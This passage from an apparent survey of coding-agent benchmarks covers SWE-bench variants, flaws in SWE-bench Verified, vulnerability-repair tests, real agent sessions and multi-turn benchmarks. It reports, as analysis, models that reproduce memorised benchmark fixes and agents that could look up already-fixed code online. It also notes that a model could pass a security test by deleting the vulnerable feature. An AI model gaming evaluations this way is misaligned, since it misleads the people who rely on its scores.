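| Multi-SWE-bench (2025) | 1,632 | seven others | more languages |
| SWE-bench-Live (2025) | 1,319 at release | Python at release | recent issues, regular additions |
| SWE-bench Pro (2025) | 1,865 | several | larger changes, written requirements |

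The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists other related benchmarks, including SWE-bench Multimodal, which adds screenshots of faulty user interfaces, and FEA-Bench, which focuses on adding features. All of these are single-shot. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out to overcome this limit with *SWE-Journey*, a multi-turn benchmark.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on SWE-bench Verified have almost no room left to improve. Claude Opus 5 has the highest score on Steel.dev's list, at 97.0%. The evaluation company Vals.ai measured that score with a simple harness that gives the model only a command line, on a board last updated on September 1, 2026. Anthropic reports 96.0% for the same model.

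Scores on SWE-bench Pro are lower but have risen quickly. In September 2025, the best models were GPT-5 at 23.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 23.1%, according to Scale Labs, which created the benchmark. By late October 2026, LLM Reference listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 81.2%, Claude Fable 5 at 80.3% and Claude Opus 5 at 79.2%.

Part of the early rise came from the test setup. Deng and colleagues also report 41.8% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, far above Scale's first figure for a model of the same name. This matters for their claim that models do much worse on commercial code. They compare a best public score of 43.6% with a best commercial score of 17.8%, but the commercial score is from Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 22.7%, about five points higher, on the public tasks in Scale's earlier comparison. The commercial results probably date from the older setup. If so, most of the apparent gap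 isn't due to the code being commercial.

The choice of harness made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on *NL2Repo-Bench*, but it does affect scores on SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The smallest version of the model scored 37.4% and 52.1%. Anthropic doesn't state which harness or set of tasks produced Fable 5.1's 81.2%, so a lead of a point or two over another model may come from those choices rather than from the model.

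### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen six points in six months to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Anthropic still published a Verified score for Claude Opus 5 in July.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

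- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded one particular implementation and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description never mentioned.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These are shares of the hard problems only. The 82 make up 16.4% of all 500 problems in the benchmark. The true share is probably a little higher, since nobody audited the other 362, though o3 could reliably solve most of those. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

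Some hidden tests reject correct patches. In pylint-4551, a user asks for type hints to be shown in the diagrams that a tool draws from Python code. The developers' solution added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name. A correct patch without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

Jimenez and colleagues anticipated this. They searched the test logs from before each fix for errors that point to missing names, and removed the items with such errors. The pylint item evidently got past that check. *SWE-Factory* found the same problem in newly collected issues and calls it "error2pass", meaning that the tests can't run until the patch supplies something they need. It recommends excluding such items because they make models look weaker than they are.

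Some tests check requirements that the issue description leaves out. The item sympy-18199 comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in one function of a mathematics library. The model receives only the third issue, about a missing solution to an equation, but the tests cover all three. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

**Solutions seen in training.** OpenAI looked for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the name of the username problem, django-11099, and wrote out most of the task description and the exact code change, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a comment from another fix word for word.

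This proves that the models had seen some of the items, but it doesn't show how much that exposure raised their scores. A better clue to the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from a later version of Django.

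The newest scores support the same conclusion. A model that scores 97.0% fails about 15 of the 500 problems. Even if all 15 were among the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, the model still passed at least about 67 problems whose tests reject correct solutions or check for things nobody requested. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what a project's developers would do. It's also possible that the reviewers were too strict. We can't distinguish these explanations from the score alone, which is a good reason to stop using it to compare models.

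An agent with internet access can look up a fix instead of remembering it. *SWE-Journey* warns that a strong model with a command line can find a newer, already fixed version of the project online. This can happen even on brand-new tasks, and the remedy is to block the agent's internet access.

Some scoring errors also favour the models. A patch can pass every test and still leave part of the bug unfixed or, as Epoch AI notes, introduce a new one that no test covers.

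SWE-bench Pro has some of these faults too. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement because signs of memorisation were much rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. But Wu and colleagues cite another benchmark project, DeepSWE, which reports that Pro's tests reject some patches that behave correctly.

### Which of these faults could a question remove?

A clarifying question can remove the second fault when the agent notices that something is missing. In the `copy` example, an agent might well ask, "Should this setting work, or do you want to get rid of it?" The answer would settle what to build, though not the exact wording of the warning. The sympy issue is harder because it reads like a complete request, so the agent has no particular reason to ask about two other bugs. It would help more if the user looked at the result and wrote, "This function has two other open issues.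 Please fix those too."

Fixing the first fault requires better tests. An agent could ask what to call its helper function, but few users would care, and a simulated user could give the right name only by reading the hidden tests. Pro states the name in advance, which is simpler, but a test that checks only the finished diagram would be better.

Letting a model ask questions does not stop it from using solutions it saw in training, and memorisation can hide the need for a question. In the single-shot format, a model that remembers `edit_only` from training gets full marks without asking, while a model that stops to ask about an unclear requirement fails because nobody answers, even though asking is the better habit.

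### Finding a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent. Detection and repair need separate tests. In detection, the model classifies a piece of code as vulnerable or not, and the harness compares its answer with a known label. In repair, the model changes the code, and the harness can run the result.

Issue resolution and vulnerability repair both depend on the surrounding project. Suppose the online shop has a function that returns any invoice by its number. The function is safe if every page that calls it first checks that the invoice belongs to the customer, but if even one page omits the check, customers can read each other's invoices. Judging whether the function is safe therefore requires reading the code that calls it.

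*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz et al., 2025) introduces JitVul, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell a vulnerable function from its nearly identical repaired version. JitVul draws on 879 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, covering 91 types. For each entry, it links a function to the change that introduced the vulnerability and the change that fixed it.

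Pairs like this expose a weakness of ordinary accuracy scores. A model that calls every function vulnerable classifies half of them correctly but gets no pair right, while random guessing gets a quarter of the pairs right. Yildiz and colleagues found that agents able to look up related functions distinguished the versions better than models that answered directly. But both were inconsistent and sometimes treated the check that made the code safe as a sign of a vulnerability.

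RepoFixEval, which Liu and colleagues place in the same category, covers both finding a problem and fixing it, whereas in SWE-bench a user has already noticed and described the bug. Including discovery brings the task closer to how security reviewers work, but RepoFixEval covers program repair in general, not only security.

### Repairing one, and proving it

A vulnerability repair benchmark can use the same two kinds of test as SWE-bench. *PatchEval* (2025) contains 1,000 known vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python projects, and for 230 of them it provides an isolated environment for running the patched project. Security tests check that the vulnerability is gone, and functionality tests check that the software still works. Without the functionality tests, a model could pass by deleting the vulnerable feature.

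The other 770 have no such environment, so they can't be scored by running the code. Building a project as it was years ago, with all its old components, is difficult, and the environment must also reproduce the vulnerability reliably.

Passing a security test is weaker evidence of a correct fix than passing an ordinary test. The username test above covers the reported fault almost completely, because a name either ends in a line break or doesn't. A security patch may block the input used in the test but not others an attacker could try. AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in 2025, therefore checks repairs in stages. It has 136 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, all found by fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs until it crashes. The harness first checks that the patched program builds and that the original crash no longer occurs. It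 then runs more fuzzing, and finally compares the program's behaviour with that of the version the developers repaired.

The last comparison catches patches that stop the crash by making the program do the wrong thing. It could also penalize a model for a different but acceptable repair, much like the narrow tests in Verified.

No vulnerability repair benchmark with user turns seems to exist. Liu and colleagues have no multi-turn group for vulnerability repair, and *SWE-Journey* doesn't describe any of the interactive benchmarks it reviews as a security test, though both may have missed a specialised one. The fixed request is a limitation here because the safest repair is sometimes to switch off a feature that customers use, and an agent should ask before doing that.

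## What does a complete, unchanging request leave out?

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions with coding agents, averaging about 13 user messages each. In half of their turns, users corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it. Single-shot benchmarks include no such turns. Several research groups have therefore taken tasks from SWE-bench Verified, made the requests less complete and measured how much the agents could recover by asking questions.

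### How people use coding agents

The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool from Entire.io. The tool saves each conversation in the developer's repository, links it to the resulting commits (saved code changes), and marks which lines the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues search public GitHub repositories for these logs and download them. By September 2026 they had sessions from 589 users in 707 repositories, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The collection is growing fast, so other papers often quote older figures. The abstract of *SWE-chat*'s first version lists 6,000 sessions.

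In 41.1% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user committed, a practice known as vibe coding. In 25.0%, the user wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other help, such as explanations or debugging. In the remaining 33.9%, they shared the writing. Vibe coding rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in the latest months.

Users also ask for many things besides patches. Explaining existing code was the most common specific request, at 18.2% of messages, followed by version control at 12.6%, and new code and debugging at 12.1% each.

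In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback if the user corrects the agent, rejects its work, reports that something is broken or changes the requirements, so the 45.7% is not a failure rate. An LLM judge identified the pushback, and it was correct on 79 of 100 messages that people had labelled, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower. Most sessions also ended reasonably well, since a second judge gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100 for success.

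Asking few questions isn't necessarily a fault either. Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 20 seconds. If a wrong guess wastes only 20 seconds, an agent might as well guess and let the user correct it. Asking first makes more sense when the agent works for an hour before the user sees anything.

SWE-chat labels users by their behavior over a whole session and doesn't count how many opening messages are vague. The most common type is the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections. A "vague requester" leaves most decisions to the agent. A "mind changer" switches goals midway, which happened in 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others. Raghavendra and colleagues studied thousands of the messages and say first requests are often brief, incomplete or vague, but they give no figure. Users seem to add details as they go far more often than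 they change their goal.

### Who is missing from the records

Everyone in SWE-chat chose to install a new tool and publish their conversations, so the sample consists of early adopters working on public code and includes no private company projects. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository.

Some failures are also missing, because a session leaves no record if the user throws away everything the agent did and commits nothing. Nobody knows how many sessions end this way, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions did and each counted as zero, their average success rating would fall from 73.2 points to 58.6.

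The numbers also go out of date quickly. Between the April and September versions, the share of agent-written code that made it into a commit rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Better agents may explain the rise, but the mix of users and agents changed as well.

Records like these can't replace a benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab, which has turned part of *SWE-chat* into a table of accepted and rejected answers, points out that exactly one system answered each prompt. If users reject one agent's work more often than another's, the first agent may be worse or its users may have harder problems. A single-shot test removes that doubt by giving every model the same request, repository and tests. This is the best argument for the format. Real sessions are hard to turn into repeatable tasks. Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 recorded sessions and could convert only 109, just under 1%.

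### Removing details and allowing questions

Another approach keeps an existing benchmark's tests and changes only the request. *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg and colleagues, 2025) rewrites formal issues the way users phrase them. Wu and colleagues cite it to support the point that first requests may be far less complete than benchmark descriptions.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, went further and removed information. They ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in three settings:

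- **Full:** the agent gets the whole issue, plus the developers' discussion of it.
- **Hidden:** the agent gets a short summary and can't ask anything.
- **Interaction:** the agent gets the same summary and has to question a simulated user, who knows the issue, the discussion and which files need to change.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries and simulated the user. In the interaction setting, the agent was told that details were missing and that it could contact the user up to three times.

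| Model | Tasks solved with questions | Share of its full-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% |

The middle column is approximate. It combines two success rates that Vijayvargiya and colleagues report for each model, one for tasks where the model asked which files to change and one for the rest. (Elsewhere they give 46% for Qwen 3 Coder and 41.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, which don't fit those rates.) On these figures, Sonnet 4 would solve about 69% of the tasks with full information.

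Asking questions helped every model. The model that gained the most solved 74% more tasks than it did in the hidden setting, where it had only the summaries. No model reached its full-information score.

The hidden setting leaves out more information than an ordinary vague request does, though. The researchers told GPT-4o to make each summary so abstract that an agent could not solve the task from it. They found that vague issues written by people contained more code snippets, error messages and steps for reproducing the bug than these summaries did. The experiment therefore shows how much an agent can recover after a severe loss of information, and it probably exaggerates the harm of everyday vagueness.

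The simulated user can also tell the model which files need to change, which someone reporting a bug may not know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the tasks in which it asked which files to change and 37.9% of the others. But it asked this in only 9% of tasks, so most of its recovery came from other answers.

Some models managed without the missing details. In one hidden task about two-digit years in dates, Qwen 3 Coder recalled several technical standards, identified the cut-off year in the code as wrong and corrected it. The correction may reflect good knowledge of the standards, or the fix may have appeared in the model's training data.

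### Starting from one sentence

*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) uses the same 500 tasks but replaces each issue with a short opening message, such as "Can you help me with the 'real_apps' argument in 'ProjectState.\_\_init\_\_()'?" The agent can write to the user at any time. Llama 3.3 70B plays the user. It has the original issue but not the code, the tests or the reference patch, and its instructions are to reveal only what the agent asks for.

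In the `real_apps` task, the developers wanted the function to accept a set (a Python collection without duplicates) and raise an error for anything else. One agent asked which types the function should accept. The user said a set, and the agent wrote code that assumed its input was a set without checking. Another agent asked a similar question but also suggested converting lists and other collections into sets. The suggestion was wrong, but it gave the user something specific to disagree with. The user replied that the code should assume a set and assert that it is one, which was the missing requirement. Only the second agent's code passed the tests.

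King and Flanigan compared three agents. The first is OpenHands, a widely used open-source agent, which they ran unmodified. The second adds instructions to clear up ambiguity with the user, following the design of Vijayvargiya and colleagues. King and Flanigan built the third, which lists what it needs to know, marks the unknown items and asks about them.

| Model | OpenHands | With instructions to ask | With a list of unknowns |
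|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

Plain OpenHands rarely asked the user for information, and it solved the fewest tasks with every model. Telling GPT-5-mini to ask raised its score by almost 20 points. A model's score on this kind of test therefore depends heavily on whether it is told to ask.

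To check that the user's answers made the difference, King and Flanigan reran 50 of the tasks with a user who always replied that they were not available. GPT-5-mini fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5 from 58% to 44%. The two smaller models lost 12 and 10 points. With only 50 tasks, each one is worth two points, but all four models dropped. GPT-5 still solved 44% of the tasks from a single, deliberately incomplete sentence. It surely solved some of them by reading the code well, and may again have solved others from memory.

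The main gap in the study is that King and Flanigan didn't run the same agents with the complete issue. GPT-5 failed 42% of the tasks, but we can't tell how many of those it would also have failed with the complete issue. An interactive benchmark needs a single-shot run of the same tasks as its control, so single-shot tests are still useful even to researchers who want to replace them.

A single-shot test is realistic for some short requests because the project's code supplies everything they leave out. In one task, the user asks whether Django's `Avg` and `Sum` functions could support `DISTINCT`, which makes a database ignore repeated values. Qwen3 Coder, the weakest of the four models, found that the related `Count` function already had this option, copied the approach and solved the task without asking the user anything.

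King and Flanigan cite OpenAI's review of SWE-bench, which found that 76% of the issues lacked at least some detail, so about a quarter were complete. But these issues are bug reports written for a project's developers, and nobody seems to have counted how many of the tasks people delegate to agents are fully specified.

### What one final score can't show

A complete request can't test whether an agent asks for missing information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a full issue or a summary of it, without saying which, and let them choose whether to ask questions. Ideally, an agent would ask about every summary and no full issues. The test was repeated with three sets of instructions, each encouraging questions more strongly than the last. Claude Sonnet 4 did best with the strongest encouragement, asking questions on 82% of the summaries and only 3% of the full issues. With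 neutral instructions, it failed to ask on 44% of the summaries.

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, whatever its instructions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had chosen it because it performs about as well as Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench, so two models with nearly the same single-shot score behaved in opposite ways when information was missing. Llama 3.1 shows that asking often isn't enough. With the strongest encouragement, it asked questions about 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full issues, so whether it asked had almost nothing to do with whether it needed to.

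These models are old by late-2026 standards, but the SWE-chat sessions, which run to September 2026, show no clear rise in how often agents ask questions.

A single-shot test doesn't show whether an agent can use a correction, because it ends when a user would say what is wrong. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in which requirements arrive in stages. When a stage failed its checks, the agent received a report of the failure and could try again up to twice. Only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct. Part of the reason is that a fix also has to leave everything else working. Of the individual repairs that succeeded, 20.9% left another stated requirement unmet.

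Pass-to-pass tests cover only features that worked before the agent started, so a single-shot benchmark can't show whether an agent later breaks its own additions. In FeatureLoop, 11.4% of the requirements that had passed an earlier check failed a later one.

**It leaves out how much work the user has to do.** Grok 4.6 completed 39 of the 61 FeatureLoop tasks and GLM 5.3 completed 40, but Grok needed an average of 2.8 corrective messages per task and GLM needed 2.0. The gap was larger in King and Flanigan's results. When instructed to ask questions, GPT-5 solved 54.6% of tasks and GPT-5-mini solved 54.2%, but GPT-5's conversations averaged 17.1 turns and GPT-5-mini's averaged 4.5. Some of GPT-5's extra turns were useless, because it often failed to end a conversation properly and sometimes repeated parts of its own instructions to the user.

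King and Flanigan conclude that a stronger coding model isn't always better at dialogue. Their data on conversation length supports this conclusion better than their breakdown by difficulty does. With their own agent, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 45 hardest problems (24.4%) and GPT-5-mini solved 9 (20.0%), a difference of only two problems.

Wu and colleagues measure effort with a score called User Correction, which gives explicit corrections full weight and gentler nudges less. This is a useful start, but counting messages misses much of the work. A user who reads 300 lines of code before writing "looks good" has spent more effort than one who glances at a screen and types "still broken". Single-shot tests also leave out the effort of writing the complete request.

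### What a simulated user costs

Adding a user can make a test much more expensive. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, a GPT 5.5 run cost $2.78 with the complete request and $9.84 when the user revealed it gradually. For Opus 4.8, the cost rose from $5.09 to $11.80. Across the four models with published prices, the gradual version cost 2.1 to 3.5 times as much. Because of the expense, the researchers ran the single-shot version only once per task.

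Conversation doesn't always cost more. In King and Flanigan's study, agents that used a list of unknowns cost an average of $0.38 per problem, compared with $0.48 for plain OpenHands, and took 51 steps instead of 61. These figures exclude the cost of running the simulated user. The savings are probably because asking a question can spare an agent a long search. In the experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, by contrast, the user kept adding requirements after the agent had written code, so the agent had to revise it.

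A simulated user can also spoil the test by making a mistake that causes the agent to fail. Raghavendra and colleagues had a model label the reasons for 287 failed runs, and about 12% of the labels were for cases where the user never passed on a necessary requirement. Single-shot requests can also be vague or unfair, as many in SWE-bench were, but every model gets the same request, while a simulated user may tell one model something it doesn't tell another. A researcher who only wants to know which of two models writes better code therefore has a good reason to leave out the simulated user.

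## How well do models follow instructions spread over several turns?

Models do worse when they receive a request in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, which scored on average 61% as high as they did with the complete prompt. The coding tasks were single functions, and coding scores fell less than the average. Benchmarks built for multi-turn coding also report lower scores, but few involve a real project, and some lack a control that would show whether the multiple turns caused the drop.

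### Cutting a prompt into pieces

Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions from existing single-shot tests and split each into "shards", short messages that together contain the same information as the original. The first shard gives the goal, and each later one adds a detail. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes him to have 60. If the melting comes in the last shard, a model that answers earlier will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 of the 20 snowballs he makes each hour melt.

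GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. After each reply, it picks the shard that best fits the conversation, rewords it and sends it, so a model can get a detail sooner by asking for it. The harness scores every full answer the model proposes, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out. Allowing several tries helps the model, but nobody tells it that information is missing, and King and Flanigan's results showed how much an instruction to ask questions can help.

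The main experiment compares three conditions, with ten runs of each instruction per model:

- **Full:** the model gets the original prompt.
- **Concat:** the model gets all the shards at once, as a bulleted list.
- **Sharded:** the model gets at most one shard per turn.

Concat tests whether the rewording lowered scores. Averaged over six kinds of task, models kept 95.1% of their Full score in Concat, so most of the 39% drop in Sharded must come from the conversation itself. Laban and colleagues also read several hundred conversations and found that errors by the simulated user or the scoring programs disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them.

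Two further experiments help explain when the drop occurs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable as soon as an instruction was split into two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. But neither model did noticeably worse when translating a German document a few sentences at a time. A model can translate each batch of sentences without changing the earlier ones, whereas a new detail about a function may require it to rewrite the whole function.

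### Lower ability or lower reliability?

Laban and colleagues split the drop into two parts. For each instruction, they take the scores $S$ from the ten runs and calculate

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude, $A$, describes how well the model does in its best runs. Unreliability, $U$, is the gap between its best and worst runs. From Full to Sharded, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models could mostly still do the tasks but had become unpredictable.

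Aptitude and unreliability are harder to separate than this suggests. Four of the six kinds of task, including coding, are graded pass or fail, so each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that passes all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it passes only six, its aptitude is still 100 but its unreliability rises to 100. Any moderate fall in the chance of success will therefore look like a loss of reliability. The result is useful to someone whose conversation has failed, since a fresh attempt may well work, but it doesn't show that ability and reliability have separate causes.

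Repeating the details gives a more convincing clue to the cause. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full prompt and 59.1 when the prompt was split over several turns. When the user added a last message that restated everything, the score rose only to 76.6. The model then had all the information, so the remaining loss probably came from its own earlier answers, which were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then stick to that answer. They advise users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

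### The coding results

The coding tasks come from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, another set of self-contained programming problems. These are the scores for some of the models, with averages calculated from all 15:

| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |
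| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Average of 15 models | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

The average coding score fell by 30%. Database queries suffered far more, with a fall of 59%.

Rewording also matters more for code than the overall 95.1% suggests. Models lost 21 points between Full and Sharded, and 6.5 of those were already lost in Concat. Almost all of Llama 3.3's drop appeared in Concat, which has only one turn, but hardly any of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Someone comparing only Full with Sharded would have attributed both models' drops to the multiple turns.

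The newest models tested, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the effect may be smaller than 39% in current models.

### Benchmarks made for multi-turn coding

Two function-level forerunners of these benchmarks keep the task the same and add feedback. MINT (2023) gives a model several attempts at a problem, with feedback from tools or in ordinary language between attempts (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*). ConvCodeWorld (2025) uses feedback to get the model to fix its bugs.

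Newer benchmarks change the request itself. *CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) follows up a programming task with the kinds of demands code reviewers make. *SR-Eval* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) refines a requirement step by step. *CodeFlowBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires one function per turn, and later functions use earlier ones. MT-Sec, Rawal and colleagues' own benchmark, tests whether code is both correct and secure. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent build a program while following a long list of rules.

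| Benchmark | Repository-level? | User turns | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIF-Bench | 52 of 122 tasks | up to 2 for those tasks, 5 or more for standalone functions | yes |
| SR-Eval | 129 of 443 tasks | 2 to 5 | yes |
| CodeFlowBench | no, though one part uses code from GitHub projects | up to 9 in that part | yes |
| MT-Sec | no | 3 | yes |
| MTAC-IFBench | yes, but the agent starts a new project | 5 to 10 | yes |

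Because the turns are fixed, the user can't object to a mistake, as a simulated user that reacts to the agent can.

### Demands from code review

CodeIF-Bench bases its follow-up instructions on 500 varied comments from real code reviews to make them realistic. GPT-4o summarized the kind of request in each comment, and two software engineers reduced the results to nine types. Seven types, such as handling errors or keeping the code simple, can apply to any function, and the other two require the model to use the project's existing code. Each of the 879 instructions comes with tests, so the benchmark doesn't need an LLM judge. CoCoPIF, another benchmark for conversational coding, also uses programmatic checks.

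CodeIF-Bench tests whether it matters when a model receives a requirement. The model gets the same extra requirement either in the first message, along with the task, or in a second message, after it has written some code. For standalone functions, the nine models' average pass rate was 43.7% when the requirement came first and 41.1% when it came later. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better when it came later.

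This is a much smaller loss than Laban and colleagues found with two pieces, probably because the first message in CodeIF-Bench is already a complete task and the model doesn't have to guess what the user wants. Adding a requirement to a clear request may do little harm by itself.

Scores fell further in longer conversations and were 16 to 24.5 points lower than with a single added demand. But by the fifth round, the code has to satisfy several demands at once, and the model never received all of them in one message. The decline therefore combines the effects of more turns and more requirements.

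These longer conversations used only standalone functions. The project tasks stopped at two rounds because models already did badly on them. On tasks that depend on code in the same file, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 56.6% of the original requests and 26.3% when the prompt included one more demand. No model solved any of the 13 tasks that depend on other files. All nine models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

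Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 6,500 single-turn examples. Its score on the original tasks rose from 45.7% to 52.8%, but its score in long conversations went from 19.3% to 19.0%. Training on single requests evidently didn't help in long conversations, at least for a model of that size.

### Building on one's own code

SR-Eval starts with a complete requirement for a function. A group of language models splits it into a core request and later changes, such as new features or unusual cases. This produces 443 tasks with 1,857 questions, each of which is one turn.

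Every turn has its own tests and a reference solution. The tests for a new turn must fail on the previous turn's solution, because otherwise a model could pass by changing nothing. This is the same idea as the fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench.

In the 129 repository-level tasks, the function belongs to a real project and the tests run there. The model also receives nearby code. Zhan and colleagues removed the Python tasks that need code from other files so that the choice of search method wouldn't affect the scores. A model can therefore solve the remaining Python tasks without searching other files for relevant code, which is often a large part of the work.

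SR-Eval runs the same conversations in two settings. In the "basic" setting, the model continues from the code it wrote in earlier turns. In the "golden" setting, the harness replaces that code with the reference solution before each new request.

Suppose a model writes the online shop's invoice function and wrongly gives yen amounts two decimals. The user then asks it to leave out refunded lines. In the basic setting, the model might make this change correctly and still fail because the rounding is wrong. In the golden setting, it starts from code that rounds correctly, so the result depends mainly on whether it can make the new change. Real use is probably somewhere in between, because a user would notice some errors and ask for corrections.

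Scores can differ greatly between the basic and golden settings. On the 40 Java project tasks, Qwen3-235B averaged 23.4% in the basic setting and 65.2% in the golden one. These averages weight every round equally, even though only four tasks have a fifth round. Weighting every question equally narrows the gap to about 33% versus 58%. On the Python project tasks, GPT-5-mini's score rose only from 39.5% to 42.4%.

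Removing mistakes may explain only part of the gain. The reference code also shows the model how the benchmark's builders interpreted earlier requests, which could help it guess what the next tests require.

Giving models correct code in the golden setting made little difference to how many tasks they completed from start to finish. Qwen3-235B completed eight of the Java project tasks (20.0%) in the basic setting and nine (22.5%) in the golden one. This makes sense because a model that passes every turn in the basic setting is already building on working code. The golden setting mainly helps with turns after a mistake, when the task as a whole has already failed.

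GPT-5-mini had the highest completion rates on the Python project tasks, at only 6.7% in the basic setting and 7.9% in the golden one. The study's 11 models, which also include versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, are well behind today's best models.

Zhan and colleagues also compared three ways of showing the model the earlier conversation: the full history, only the latest code and the new request, or all the user's requests without any code. With the latest code, Qwen3-Coder completed 32.5% of the Java project tasks, compared with 15.0% with the full history and none with the requests alone. But on the Python project tasks, the requests alone worked slightly better than either alternative. Laban and colleagues' advice to start afresh with all the requirements is therefore less clear-cut when there is existing code to preserve.

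### Functions that use earlier functions

CodeFlowBench tests another kind of dependence between turns. It lists the functions in a working program and orders them so that each comes after the functions it uses. The model then writes one function per turn. For the shop, it would write `round_price` before `invoice_total`.

The larger part of the benchmark has 5,258 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The other part takes code from GitHub projects, but the model receives descriptions of the functions and the earlier code and doesn't explore a whole project, so "repository-based" would be a better description than "repository-level".

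For comparison, the model also writes all the functions in one response. These are the pass rates on the GitHub part:

| Model | All at once | One function per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.7% | 33.9% |

About 43% of the GitHub problems need only one turn, so most of the loss presumably occurs in the remaining 57%, where it must be larger than the table shows. In the multi-turn version, the model has to settle on one function before it sees the detailed description of the next, a disadvantage that a developer who plans a program in advance wouldn't have.

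Wang and colleagues report that scores fall as the number of turns rises and that even the best models fail on problems with more than six turns. But the contest problems with more turns are also harder. Those with more than seven have an average Codeforces difficulty rating of nearly 2,900, which would make them difficult in any format. The comparison between the two formats is better evidence, because it uses the same problems.

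Contest problems and project code seem to be difficult for different reasons. For Gemini 3 Flash, 52.3% of the errors on contest problems came from incomplete reasoning, such as missing a special case. On the GitHub part, the largest share of errors (41.0%) came from misunderstanding the instructions or how the functions should fit together.

### Code that is correct and secure

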